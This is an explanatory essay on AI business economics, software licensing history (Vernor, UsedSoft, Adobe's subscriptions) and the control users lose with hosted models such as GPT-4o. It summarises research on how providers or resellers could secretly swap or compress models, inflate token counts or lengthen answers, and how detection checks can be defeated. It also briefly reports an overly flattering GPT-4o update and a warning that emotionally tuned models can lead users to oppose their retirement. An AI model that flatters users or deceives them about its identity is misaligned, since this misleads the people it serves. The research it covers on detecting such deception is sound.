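Will Sommer, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, estimated in April 2026 that AI companies would need close to $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2029 to justify the spending on data centres, as Tangermann reports. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $108 billion. Reaching $2 trillion from there would take more than an 18-fold increase in about three years. The target is very high even though revenue at Google, Meta, Microsoft and others would also count toward it.

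Gartner also calculated that token use would have to grow 50,000 to 100,000 times by 2030, assuming a 10% profit on each token. Most of that growth would offset falling prices. The two companies' revenue was about $42 billion a year at the beginning of 2026, so $2 trillion would be roughly 50 times as much. If revenue grows 50-fold while token use grows 50,000-fold, the average price per token must fall by a factor of about a thousand. If prices fell more slowly, far fewer tokens would be enough.

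Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, and *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the drop partly to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Falling share prices make it more expensive for suppliers like Oracle to raise money, although they don't show that the sceptics are right about demand. The higher cost of raising money could delay the computers even if customers want them.

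Optimists can point out that AI revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate track records, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion in July. The revenue they later reported for the third quarter supports his count, even after the correction to OpenAI's annualized figure.

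AI experts' forecasts were also too cautious, while company leaders' forecasts were slightly too optimistic. This matters for OpenAI's plan because its $350 billion figure for 2030 comes from company leaders. The past forecasts also covered revenue, not profit, and OpenAI's loss increased even in a quarter when its sales grew by half.

Anthropic's share sale gave the optimists their best evidence about financing, because it took place two weeks after the November 5 fall. The public sale raised about $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), more than the $81.3 billion first reported, because the banks used their option to buy additional shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other chip companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. Most of the money therefore came from investors who don't sell computing to Anthropic.

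Adding the $131.9 billion that Anthropic held at the end of September brings the total to about $250 billion, or 55% of what the company expects to owe by the end of 2030. Even if its growth stopped, Anthropic could keep paying for several years, which would give it time to renegotiate contracts or find new customers.

OpenAI has a smaller financial cushion. Its February funding round covers about 40% of the cash it expects to use up by 2030. In November, it reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It still needs more than $150 billion. Parekh expects OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2027, which would let investors compare its accounts with Anthropic's in detail.

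## How did software move from copies people owned to services they rent?

For decades, people bought a program once and kept their copy. The internet then let publishers deliver programs by download and check each copy against a customer's account. In the 2010s, many publishers stopped selling copies and began renting access by the month. Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, did this in 2013, even though its programs still ran on customers' own computers. Frontier models are much harder to run at home, and their developers also have commercial reasons not to hand out copies.

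### Copies in a box

In the 1990s, software buyers typically got a disc and a perpetual licence, which let them use that copy indefinitely for one payment. Autodesk sold AutoCAD, a drawing program for architects and engineers, this way. A new licence for AutoCAD 2000 cost $3,750, but customers with the previous version could upgrade for $495.

Under American copyright law, the owner of a copy may resell it without asking the copyright holder. This rule, the first sale doctrine, goes back to a 1908 Supreme Court case about a publisher that printed a notice in a book forbidding shops to sell it for less than a dollar. The court decided that the publisher could control only the first sale of each copy. Software owners need a second right, because a computer copies a program into its memory to run it, and copying normally requires permission. Congress allowed this copying without permission,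 but only for people who own their copy of the program, so someone who only holds a licence gets neither right from the law.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* in 2010. Timothy Vernor, who sold used goods on eBay, had bought four old copies of AutoCAD in 2007 from a firm that had upgraded at a discount and had agreed to destroy them. He sold two for roughly $600 each. Autodesk complained to eBay every time he listed a copy, eBay suspended his account for a month, and Vernor went to court.

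The trial judge sided with Vernor because Autodesk had never expected its discs back. The appeals court disagreed, holding that a customer licenses a copy rather than owning it if the copyright owner says so, significantly restricts transfers and places notable restrictions on use. Autodesk's agreement barred customers from passing on the program without Autodesk's consent or using it outside the Western Hemisphere. The firm that sold Vernor his copies had therefore never owned them and had no right to sell them, and anyone who installed a copy bought from Vernor would infringe Autodesk's copyright.

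A publisher writes its own licences, so it can word them to meet all three conditions. But Autodesk had a reasonable argument about prices. If customers could upgrade for $495 and sell the old copy for $600, they would get the new version and $105, and Autodesk would probably have to end the discount. The American Library Association countered that such licences could eliminate the second-hand market and make it harder to preserve software that is no longer on sale. The judges called both sides' arguments serious, but said that precedent decided the case and that Congress was free to change the law.

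### The opposite answer in Europe

Two years later, the European Union's highest court reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Oracle sold database software for a single fee, under a licence that had no end date and forbade transfers. About 85% of Oracle's customers downloaded the program instead of getting a disc, according to Mondaq (2012). UsedSoft, a German company, bought licences that Oracle's customers no longer needed and resold them.

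The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that lets a customer use a copy of its software indefinitely for a fee has sold that copy, even if the customer downloaded it, and can't forbid its resale (*An author of software cannot oppose the resale of his 'used' licences*, 2012). The judges reasoned that suppliers could otherwise escape the rule by calling a sale a "license" (extract in *Usedsoft Gmbh v Oracle International Corp*). The first customer has to make its own copy unusable before reselling, and it can't split up a licence for 25 users to sell only the part it doesn't need.

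This protection depends on the licence having no end date. A publisher that rents out its program by the month hasn't sold a copy, so customers have nothing to resell. Internet Cases' *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), published on the day of the ruling, made a similar point about American law. It argued that resale rights belong to owners of physical copies, so they matter less once software moves to the cloud.

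That gives publishers a reason to prefer subscriptions. ValueLicensing, a British reseller, alleges that Microsoft restricted the supply of used licences, partly by encouraging customers to switch from perpetual licences to subscriptions. Microsoft denies the allegations, according to DWF's *Microsoft finds software resale can be exhausting* (2026). SCL's *Court of Appeal dismisses appeal relating to "used" software licences* (2026) reports that the English Court of Appeal rejected Microsoft's copyright defence in July 2026. Under the ruling, businesses that bought perpetual Windows and Office licences in bulk may resell them one by one, even if their contracts prohibit it. The appeal didn't settle whether Microsoft had broken competition law.

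### What do people think "Buy Now" means?

Publishers began checking copies after the sale when software was still sold on discs. AutoCAD stopped working after a month unless the customer entered an activation code, which Autodesk issued only if nobody else had registered that serial number. Online stores created a permanent link between the seller and the copy by tying each purchase to an account. In 2009, Amazon used this kind of link to delete copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from the Kindles of customers who had paid for them.

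Perzanowski and Hoofnagle's *What We Buy When We Buy Now* tested whether customers understand these purchases. In 2016, the researchers showed 1,299 American internet users a realistic but fictional online shop, where each person picked a book, album or film. Each person then saw one of four product pages. Three offered a digital version, with a "Buy Now" button, a "License Now" button or a short list of what buyers could and couldn't do. The fourth offered a paperback, CD or Blu-ray disc with a "Buy Now" button.

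These are the answers of the 333 people who saw "Buy Now" next to a digital product:

| Belief about the digital product | Share who agreed | Typical licence terms |
|---|---|---|
| I own it | 83% | Licensed, not sold |
| I can keep it as long as I want | 86% | Seller may end access |
| I can lend it or give it away | Over 40% for each | Forbidden, with a few exceptions for lending |
| I can leave it to someone in my will | Nearly 30% | Transfers forbidden |
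| I can resell it | 16% | Forbidden |
| I can make copies for others | 14% | Forbidden |

The shop's terms of use explained the restrictions, but only 14 of the 970 people who saw a digital product opened them.

The "License Now" button cut the share of e-book shoppers who thought they would own the book from 86% to 50%, but it did little to correct their beliefs about specific rights. The short list did more to correct those beliefs. It lowered the share of people who thought they could resell what they bought from 12% to 6% for e-books and from 17% to 6% for music. Neither the button nor the list helped much with films.

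In *Understanding ownership and property in the Digital Age*, Manne and Turkewitz (2017) object that the researchers never asked what it means to "own" something. In *Truthiness on the Market*, Perzanowski dismisses their critique as "laughably inaccurate". The objection has some force against the 83% figure, and the original paper treats that answer as a general impression that can't be right or wrong. But the objection doesn't account for the answers about lending or resale, which are much more specific.

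Some people also underestimate their rights. Of those who saw a physical product, 36% wrongly thought they couldn't resell it. The experiment didn't include computer programs, and buyers of business software may well read contracts more carefully than people buying albums.

A subscription is clearer in this respect, because a monthly bill reminds customers that they are renting.

### Adobe stops selling copies

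Adobe used to sell its design programs for hundreds of dollars or more and release updates every 18 to 20 months, according to the finance magazine CFO. In November 2011, Adobe announced that it would move toward subscriptions. Its finance chief, Mark Garrett, said in McKinsey's *Reborn in the cloud* that the company had been selling about three million copies a year for a long time and had increased revenue by raising prices. Revenue also came in bursts. A news report quoted in the blog post *Adobe Creative Suite going subscription-only* (2013) described how hard it was to persuade customers to upgrade every two years.

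On May 6, 2013, Adobe said it would release no new versions of Creative Suite, its package of design programs. The replacement, Creative Cloud, would start at $50 a month for an individual (Ortutay, 2013, *Adobe shifts to subscriptions for software package*). *Photoshop's future*, in The Christian Science Monitor, compared this with a one-time price of $2,599. Customers could still buy the last version, CS6, for a while (CG Channel, *Adobe kills Creative Suites, moves to Creative Cloud*).

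Photoshop still ran on customers' own computers after it moved to Creative Cloud. Adobe (2013) described the new versions as desktop applications, and customers installed them much as they had installed the old ones. The cloud was mainly for storing and sharing files. Adobe could have kept selling perpetual licences for Photoshop but chose not to. It still sold them for other products, and in September 2013, Adobe (2013) assured technical writers that the next versions of FrameMaker and RoboHelp would still have them.

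eWeek's *Adobe Creative Cloud Move Elevates Company, Stymies Users* reported that many customers disliked Adobe's move to Creative Cloud. Breakingviews' *Adobe boss strains to make the Harvard grade again* cites "What were they thinking?" as a headline from the time.

| Adobe | Fiscal 2013 | Fiscal 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Cloud subscriptions at year end | 1.4 million | 3.5 million |
| Yearly value of creative subscriptions at year end | $0.77bn | $1.67bn |
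| Recurring share of fourth-quarter revenue | 44% | 66% |
| Total revenue | $4.0bn | $4.1bn |
| Net profit | $290m | $254m |

The 2013 subscription figures come from eWeek. For 2014, the number of subscriptions comes from VentureBeat's *Adobe sees strong Q4 with 644K new paying Creative Cloud subscribers*, their yearly value from Adobe (2014), the recurring share from Channelweb's *Adobe ends 2014 with set of strong financial results*, and revenue and profit from Display Daily's *Adobe Result 15/12/2014* (2014).

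Adobe's subscriptions more than doubled in a year, while its total revenue rose by only 2.2% and its profit fell. This is to be expected, because a customer who would have paid $2,599 at once now pays $600 in the first year. Adobe has to wait more than four years to collect the same amount, and a company with little cash might not have survived that wait.

Adobe's shares had risen almost sixfold by mid-2018, according to Fortune (2018), and Breakingviews puts the gain from the switch to the peak in November 2021 at nearly 1,400%. Subscriptions don't explain all of this gain, because Adobe also built a large business in marketing and analytics software, and technology shares in general rose a lot in those years. But other software companies could see that a publisher could anger its customers, report lower profits for a time and still end up worth far more.

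### Competing with your own past sales

Economists had explained much earlier why a company might prefer to rent. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that anyone who sells something durable competes with their own earlier sales. *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) discusses his example of one person who owns all the land in the United States. The owner would like to sell a limited amount at a high price, but could then earn more by selling some of the remaining land at a slightly lower price, and then more at a still lower one. Buyers who expect this will wait, so the owner can't get the high price even at the start.

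*Durable-Goods Monopolists* (Bulow, 1982) turned this idea into a two-period model, which the lecture slides *Durable Good Monopoly* work through. Suppose a program is useful for two years and costs nothing to copy. Its 100 potential users value a year's use at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. A dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar today.

If the publisher rents out the program, its best price is $50 a year. Fifty people rent it each year, and the publisher earns $5,000 over the two years.

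The publisher could earn the same by selling two years' use to those 50 people for $100 each, but only if they believed the price would never fall. Once they had bought, the publisher could offer the program to everyone else for $25 and earn another $625. A customer who values a year's use at $55 can predict this price cut. They would gain $10 by buying two years' use now ($110 of use for $100), but $30 by waiting a year ($55 of use for $25). They therefore wait, and the plan to sell at $100 fails.

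If the publisher sells copies, it earns the most by charging $90 in the first year and $30 in the second. The 40 customers who value the software most buy immediately. The one among them who values it least would pay up to $60 for a year's use, and so gains $30 whether they pay $90 for two years or wait and pay $30 for one. Another 30 people buy in the second year. The publisher earns $3,600 in the first year and $900 in the second, a total of $4,500, which is 10% less than it would earn by renting.

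In general, let δ be today's value of a dollar received next year, and let both the number of customers and the highest valuation be 1. Renting then earns (1 + δ)/4 and selling earns (2 + δ)²/(4(4 + δ)), so renting earns more whenever δ is above zero.

Customers are better off if the publisher sells. In the example, 70 people end up using the program instead of 50, and their combined gain is $3,250 instead of $2,500.

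The model leaves out several things that protect real sellers. The slides mention a reputation for never cutting prices and a steady arrival of new customers. McAfee and Wiseman show that even a tiny cost of production capacity overturns Coase's most extreme prediction, that prices fall all the way to cost. *Marketing Channels and the Durable Goods Monopolist* finds that a manufacturer that depends on intermediaries, such as shops, prefers them to sell its product rather than rent it out. This may help explain why publishers sold boxed software and turned to renting once they could reach customers directly online.

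Adobe's history fits only part of the theory, because the company had been raising its prices, not cutting them. Its problem was that old copies of Photoshop kept working. Suppose a designer gets $600 of value a year from an old version and would get $700 from the new one. If the designer owns the old version, the upgrade is worth at most $100 a year to them. A designer who rents and has no old copy might pay up to $700, unless a competitor charges less. Renting out Photoshop gradually freed Adobe from competing with its own older versions.

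### Cheaper to start, more expensive to keep

Whether a subscription is a good deal for the buyer depends on how long they need the program. The table uses Adobe's 2013 prices and assumes, for illustration, that an upgrade costs $500 and comes out every 20 months.

| Total paid after | Rent at $50 a month | Buy once for $2,599 | Buy once and take every upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $600 | $2,599 | $2,599 |
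| 4 years | $2,400 | $2,599 | $3,599 |
| 10 years | $6,000 | $2,599 | $5,099 |

On these assumptions, renting is cheaper for about the first eight and a half years for a new customer who wants every upgrade. A freelancer who needs the programs for a three-month job pays $150, and a student can start without paying $2,599 upfront. CreativePro's *Adobe Ends the Creative Suite Era and Embraces the Cloud* compared the choice to buying one DVD a month or having access to thousands of films on Netflix. In the blog post mentioned above, the writer first took the subscription for a price increase but, after running the numbers, thought most people would pay less.

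People who already owned the suite had more reason to complain. Buying every upgrade would have cost them an average of $25 a month. The $50 subscription was twice that, and owners who were happy with their old version had been paying nothing.

Subscribers also get new features when they are ready, instead of waiting up to 20 months for the next boxed version. But owners could withhold their money from a disappointing version and keep using their old copy. Subscribers who dislike an update must accept it or cancel and lose the program.

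### Why OpenAI rented out GPT-3

OpenAI opened its API on June 11, 2020, to give customers access to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. Customers sent in text and received the model's continuation, but not a copy of the model. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were very large, which made them expensive to run and hard for small organisations to use. And OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if the model stayed on its own machines.

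Only the reason about size concerns the cost of running the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. Many users can also share one machine, which makes each answer much cheaper. Running Photoshop remotely had no comparable advantage, because its customers already had suitable computers. Even if OpenAI had given GPT-3 away, most people would have paid someone else to run it.

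But size doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the parameters, because it could have sold access and also published the model for cloud companies to offer. Chinese developers have since done this even with very large models such as Kimi K2. OpenAI's argument that an API helps smaller businesses is a good reason to offer one, but not to prevent other companies from offering the same model.

Revenue is one reason for a company to be the only host of its model, because it can then charge much more for access. This is a business choice, as Adobe's move to subscriptions was, though OpenAI also argued that the money would pay for research.

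Coase's problem would also be severe for anyone who sold copies of a model. The cost of a given level of ability falls so quickly that buyers would have good reason to wait, and last year's copies would compete with this year's model. Companies that sell tokens avoid this problem because customers use the tokens up and have to pay again for the next answer.

OpenAI also cited misuse as a reason not to publish GPT-3. It reviewed each application before it could go live and said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or deception. It could not have done that with a published model, because it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. This safety argument doesn't depend on profit, although the same control also lets OpenAI refuse customers for other reasons. OpenAI later quoted its arguments about revenue and misuse to explain the 2020 decision in a comment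 to the NTIA, a US government agency.

OpenAI has since softened its position. In January 2025, after DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead, Sam Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology, according to Fortune (2025). Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, told the magazine that an open-weight model would let OpenAI reach customers who don't want to use ChatGPT or its API. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025 but continued to offer its strongest models only as a service.

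## What control do users lose when a model runs on the provider's computers?

People who run a program on their own computers can stay on the version they like, connect it to other software, keep their files private and go on using it even if the developer objects. ChatGPT and Claude subscribers need the provider's cooperation for all of this. Some of this loss of control is unavoidable when a model runs remotely, because users have to send their text to the provider's machine and can't look inside it. Much of the rest comes from terms that the provider chose and could change.

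### GPT-4o: removed, restored, removed again

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Thousands of people protested within hours, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

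*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. Posts that complained about losing the choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in the decision (27.7% against 14.9%), but they weren't significantly more likely to express grief. Lai takes this as a sign that removing the choice helped turn private disappointment into collective protest. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

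Some complaints were about quality. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions, quotes a user who thought the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to adapt their work and preferred its warmth. It added that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave users more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

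The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was. It may count everyone who used ChatGPT, including the majority on the free version, who probably couldn't select GPT-4o. If 8.5% of users were paying, as in the later figures, 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of those who could select it. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Activity peaked around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, so they represent the protesters much better than they do GPT-4o's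 users in general.

Developers kept more access than subscribers did. OpenAI made no immediate change to GPT-4o in the API, but on February 17 it removed the API name that pointed to the version used in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so developers could still use a version of GPT-4o, but not the later version that subscribers had been defending.

Keeping an old model available gets more expensive per user as people leave it, because fewer requests share each machine. OpenAI said that retiring models lets it focus on the ones most people use.

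There was also a safety argument for retiring GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, and it later listed less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. These concerns may be a good reason to change how a companion behaves, but they don't help someone who used GPT-4o to run a business.

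### How much notice do users get?

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final removal. GPT-5.1, a replacement that OpenAI had cited as one of the improved models, left ChatGPT 26 days after GPT-4o, on March 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Enterprise customers got six extra days with GPT-5.

API customers usually get longer notice. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days before it retires a publicly released model. With 60 days, a company that had built 20 automated processes on the model would have an average of three days to test and adapt each one.

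In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights (the parameters) of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Storing them costs little, since a trillion parameters at one byte each fit on a single hard drive. Keeping machines ready to run the models is expensive, and Anthropic didn't promise to do that. The commitment means a retired Claude model could return one day, but it gives customers no right to use it in the meantime.

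### Which model answered?

The model a user selects isn't always the one that writes the answer. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to a reasoning model or GPT-5, even when the subscriber had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced the change early that month, but many users seem to have learned of it only when Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-chat. OpenAI presented the switching as a safety measure, and saving money is an unlikely motive because reasoning models write more tokens.

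A provider can also change a model's behaviour without replacing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third.

A provider under cost pressure has an obvious motive to secretly switch to a cheaper model. Suppose a company hosts Llama 3 70B and charges $1 per million tokens. At the costs Erdil calculated, its profit is $0.30 if it stores each parameter in 16 bits. Compressing the model to 8 bits per parameter more than doubles that, to $0.63, and few customers would notice. A host that is short of machines also has a reason to compress the model, since doing so lets it serve more people.

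OpenAI and Anthropic have a weaker motive to deceive users than an anonymous reseller does, because they have more to lose. Some of their customers spend millions of dollars a year and could leave if they discovered a deception. Both companies can also save money openly by cutting allowances or raising the rate at which a model uses them up.

The strongest evidence of model substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the developer's permission. It compared answers from 24 combinations of reseller and model with the typical answers of known models. Eleven combinations failed this check, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and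 about 37% through the resellers.

A failed check doesn't prove that a reseller meant to deceive anyone, but a drop from 84% to 37% is too large for customers to ignore. Zhang and colleagues also found 187 academic papers that had used such services, so some published results may describe the wrong model.

### Can users check for themselves?

In an early attempt in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Chauvin and colleagues note that these were openly different versions. The study showed that an update can make a model much worse at a particular task, but it didn't show that OpenAI had secretly changed a fixed version.

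*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a customer could detect a model substitution that the provider was trying to hide.

| Method | What it can detect | How a provider can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the writing style | A different model, with about 98% accuracy in earlier research | Compress the right model to 8 bits; accuracy falls to about 50%, the same as guessing |
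| Ask the model what it is | The model's family and developer | Add a hidden instruction to give another name |
| Run a standard test | A much weaker model | Compress the model; Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% instead of 78.2% |
| Compare many answers with genuine ones | Full replacement of some larger models | Substitute only 20% of requests |
| Compare the probabilities of tokens | Even small changes | Withhold the probabilities |

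Comparing probabilities works best because a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and almost any change to the model shifts them slightly. But the customer needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, and nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a copy of their closed models. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined provider.

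They thought secure hardware was more promising. The chip isolates the model and its software from the rest of the machine and gives the customer a signed record of what it has loaded. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens per second by less than 3%. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to offer the service.

A customer without a genuine copy can still compare a service with its past behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 API services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of this monitoring costs 14 cents per model, compared with $146 or more for the older methods they tested.

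They found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 OpenAI services they followed. This is good evidence that those versions stayed stable, but it isn't evidence about the ChatGPT app. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models hosted by other companies. The method doesn't show whether a change came from a new model or new server software, and the two hosts that replied to questions wouldn't give details.

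Users can now check very cheaply whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to serve. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on the fact that models asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random choose some answers more often than others. If the official model picks 7 in 60% of its replies and a reseller's version picks it in 25%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance after 50 repetitions. The test uses five such questions and 250 requests in all, costs less than five cents, and caught most substitutions among 16 models.

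The test can also give false alarms if the reseller merely adds its own hidden instructions, and a reseller that recognises the questions could pass by sending them to the real model. More importantly, the test treats the official service as genuine, so it can expose a dishonest reseller but can't show whether OpenAI itself has changed something.

Providers also decide which measurements are possible. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers removed or restricted a setting after researchers had used it to reconstruct a model's full probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned any probabilities.

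### Who counts the tokens?

Customers who pay by use also rely on the provider to count tokens correctly. A model can write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the same letters can also form four. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) that a dishonest provider could report four and double the charge, and the customer would see the same word.

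Reporting every word as single letters would look suspicious to a customer who could see the model's probabilities. The researchers therefore wrote a program that splits a few tokens and reports the longer version only if the model could plausibly have produced it. With a small Llama model, the program raised the bill by up to 11.2% under the loosest definition of "plausible" and 0.28% under the strictest. It worked mainly at settings that make answers unusually varied, as in creative writing. The experiment shows that a provider could profit from overcharging, but it does not show that any company does so.

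One proposal is to charge by the character instead of by the token. If a million tokens cost $10 and a token averages four characters, the equivalent price is $2.50 per million characters. "Damascus" then costs the same however the provider splits it into tokens. The provider's profit would vary more, because some texts and languages need more tokens for the same number of characters.

This remedy doesn't work for text the customer never receives. *Token Inflation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's o1 and o3 returned a short summary of their reasoning but billed for all of the reasoning. Auditors checking the hidden reasoning often have to rely on evidence from the company they are auditing.

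A provider could also count the model's output honestly but make the model write more. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of doing this, including a hidden instruction to explain everything at length. Each made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

One way to detect a service that lengthens its answers unnecessarily is to send each question twice, once as written and once with a request for a longer answer. A normal service writes much more the second time, while one that already lengthens its answers has little room to add more. In the laboratory, this test caught 85% of cases on average and raised few false alarms.

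Chen and colleagues then tested 15 outside services that sell OpenAI's models, and seven showed signs of stretching. The researchers stress that this doesn't prove intent. All seven advertised newer models, while none of the four services selling the older GPT-4o mini failed. The researchers had set up the test on much smaller open-weight models, so an honest service could fail if the newer models write long answers anyway.

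A provider that charges by the token earns more from long answers. One that charges a flat fee mostly has the opposite incentive, because short answers and cheaper models save it money. Subscribers therefore have more reason to worry about getting too little work from the model, and API customers about paying for too much.

### Tools and private data

A user with a local copy of a model can connect any program to it. Subscribers can't always do this; Anthropic, for example, excluded OpenClaw from its subscription plans. But excluded tools still worked through the API, so the restriction came from the plan's terms, not from where Claude runs.

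The provider's machine has to process a prompt to answer it, but it doesn't have to keep the prompt for long. Providers may want to keep text longer to investigate misuse or train new models. A hacker can steal a stored copy, and a court can demand it.

Some customers can't accept that risk. A law firm that has promised its clients to delete their files can't send them to a service that keeps copies. Anthropic's S-1 discusses data-retention issues with Claude Fable, and Mowshowitz lists them with unpopular Opus models and a strong competitor as reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter. If that is right, retention terms can reduce a provider's sales, so large customers have some leverage over those terms, much more than an individual on a $20 plan has.

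### Keeping access at all

Remote services sometimes fail, and Anthropic's terms don't guarantee uninterrupted service. A service that works 99.5% of the time is still unavailable for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. A home computer can break down for longer, but its owner can repair it or move the program to another machine, while customers of a closed model have to wait or use a different model.

Access also depends on where customers live. People in China, Russia and Iran can't use OpenAI's API directly, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it doesn't support, according to Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell the API from unsupported countries. A suspension can stop every program a business has connected to the account.

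These blocks help explain why the shadow APIs exist, but customers who turn to them usually can't tell who runs them. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, 15 were run by individuals who didn't disclose their identities, and four have already closed.

Customers can also lose access without breaking any rule. Fable 5's subscribers lost access in June 2026 when US government restrictions took the model offline, while a downloaded copy would have kept working.

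### Stallman's objection

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argues in *Who does that server really serve?* that people shouldn't use such services at all. The movement holds that users should be able to study, change and share the programs they run. He writes that people can control a program someone else wrote, but "you can never have control over a service someone else runs".

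The argument concerns jobs that users could do with their own copy of a program. The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* gives the example of translating a letter. If you translate it on your own computer, you decide which version of the program to use and who sees the letter, but if you send it to a server, the operator decides both, and the state can force the operator to hand the letter over. Stallman calls using a server for such a job "Service as a Software Substitute". The GNU Project's *Network Services Aren't Free or Nonfree; They Raise Other Issues* compares it to running a program with surveillance features and a universal back door.

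Most of what people do with ChatGPT fits this description, since summarising a report or fixing a program is the user's own work. Stallman also doesn't care whether the software on the server is free, because users can't change the copy that the operator runs. The monitoring results support this point, since nearly all the suspected changes affected models whose parameters anyone could download, and customers who used a hosted version still got the change.

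But the argument does not distinguish losses that would remain under any contract from those that would disappear if the provider agreed to different terms.

| Control | What remote running makes unavoidable | What the provider could agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a version | Someone has to keep machines running for it | Support until a fixed date, perhaps for a higher price |
| Knowing which model answered | The user can't inspect the machine | Name the model with every answer and offer proof from secure hardware |
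| Choosing tools | Nothing | Accept any tool that stays within the allowance |
| Keeping data private | The machine has to process the text | Delete it afterwards and never train on it |
| Keeping access | The provider can switch the service off | Give notice, reasons and a chance to appeal |

A provider's promise protects a customer less than control would, because the provider can break it and the customer may not find out. Still, a company that could sue over a broken five-year guarantee would be in a much better position than GPT-4o's users, who got 15 days' notice.

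### What users get in return

The most practical reply to Stallman is that few people could run these models themselves. At $2 per chip-hour, the eight-chip machine that DeepSeek used for its models would cost $11,520 for a 30-day month, and a single user would leave it idle most of the time. A subscriber pays $20 to $200 a month and shares the machines with others. Users cannot buy a copy of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so following Stallman's advice would mean using an open-weight model instead or going without.

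Providers can also fix problems quickly. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, users got the correction without installing anything. People with their own copies would have had to hear about the problem and replace the model themselves, and some never would have. But OpenAI had also delivered the faulty update automatically, and someone with a local copy could have refused it.

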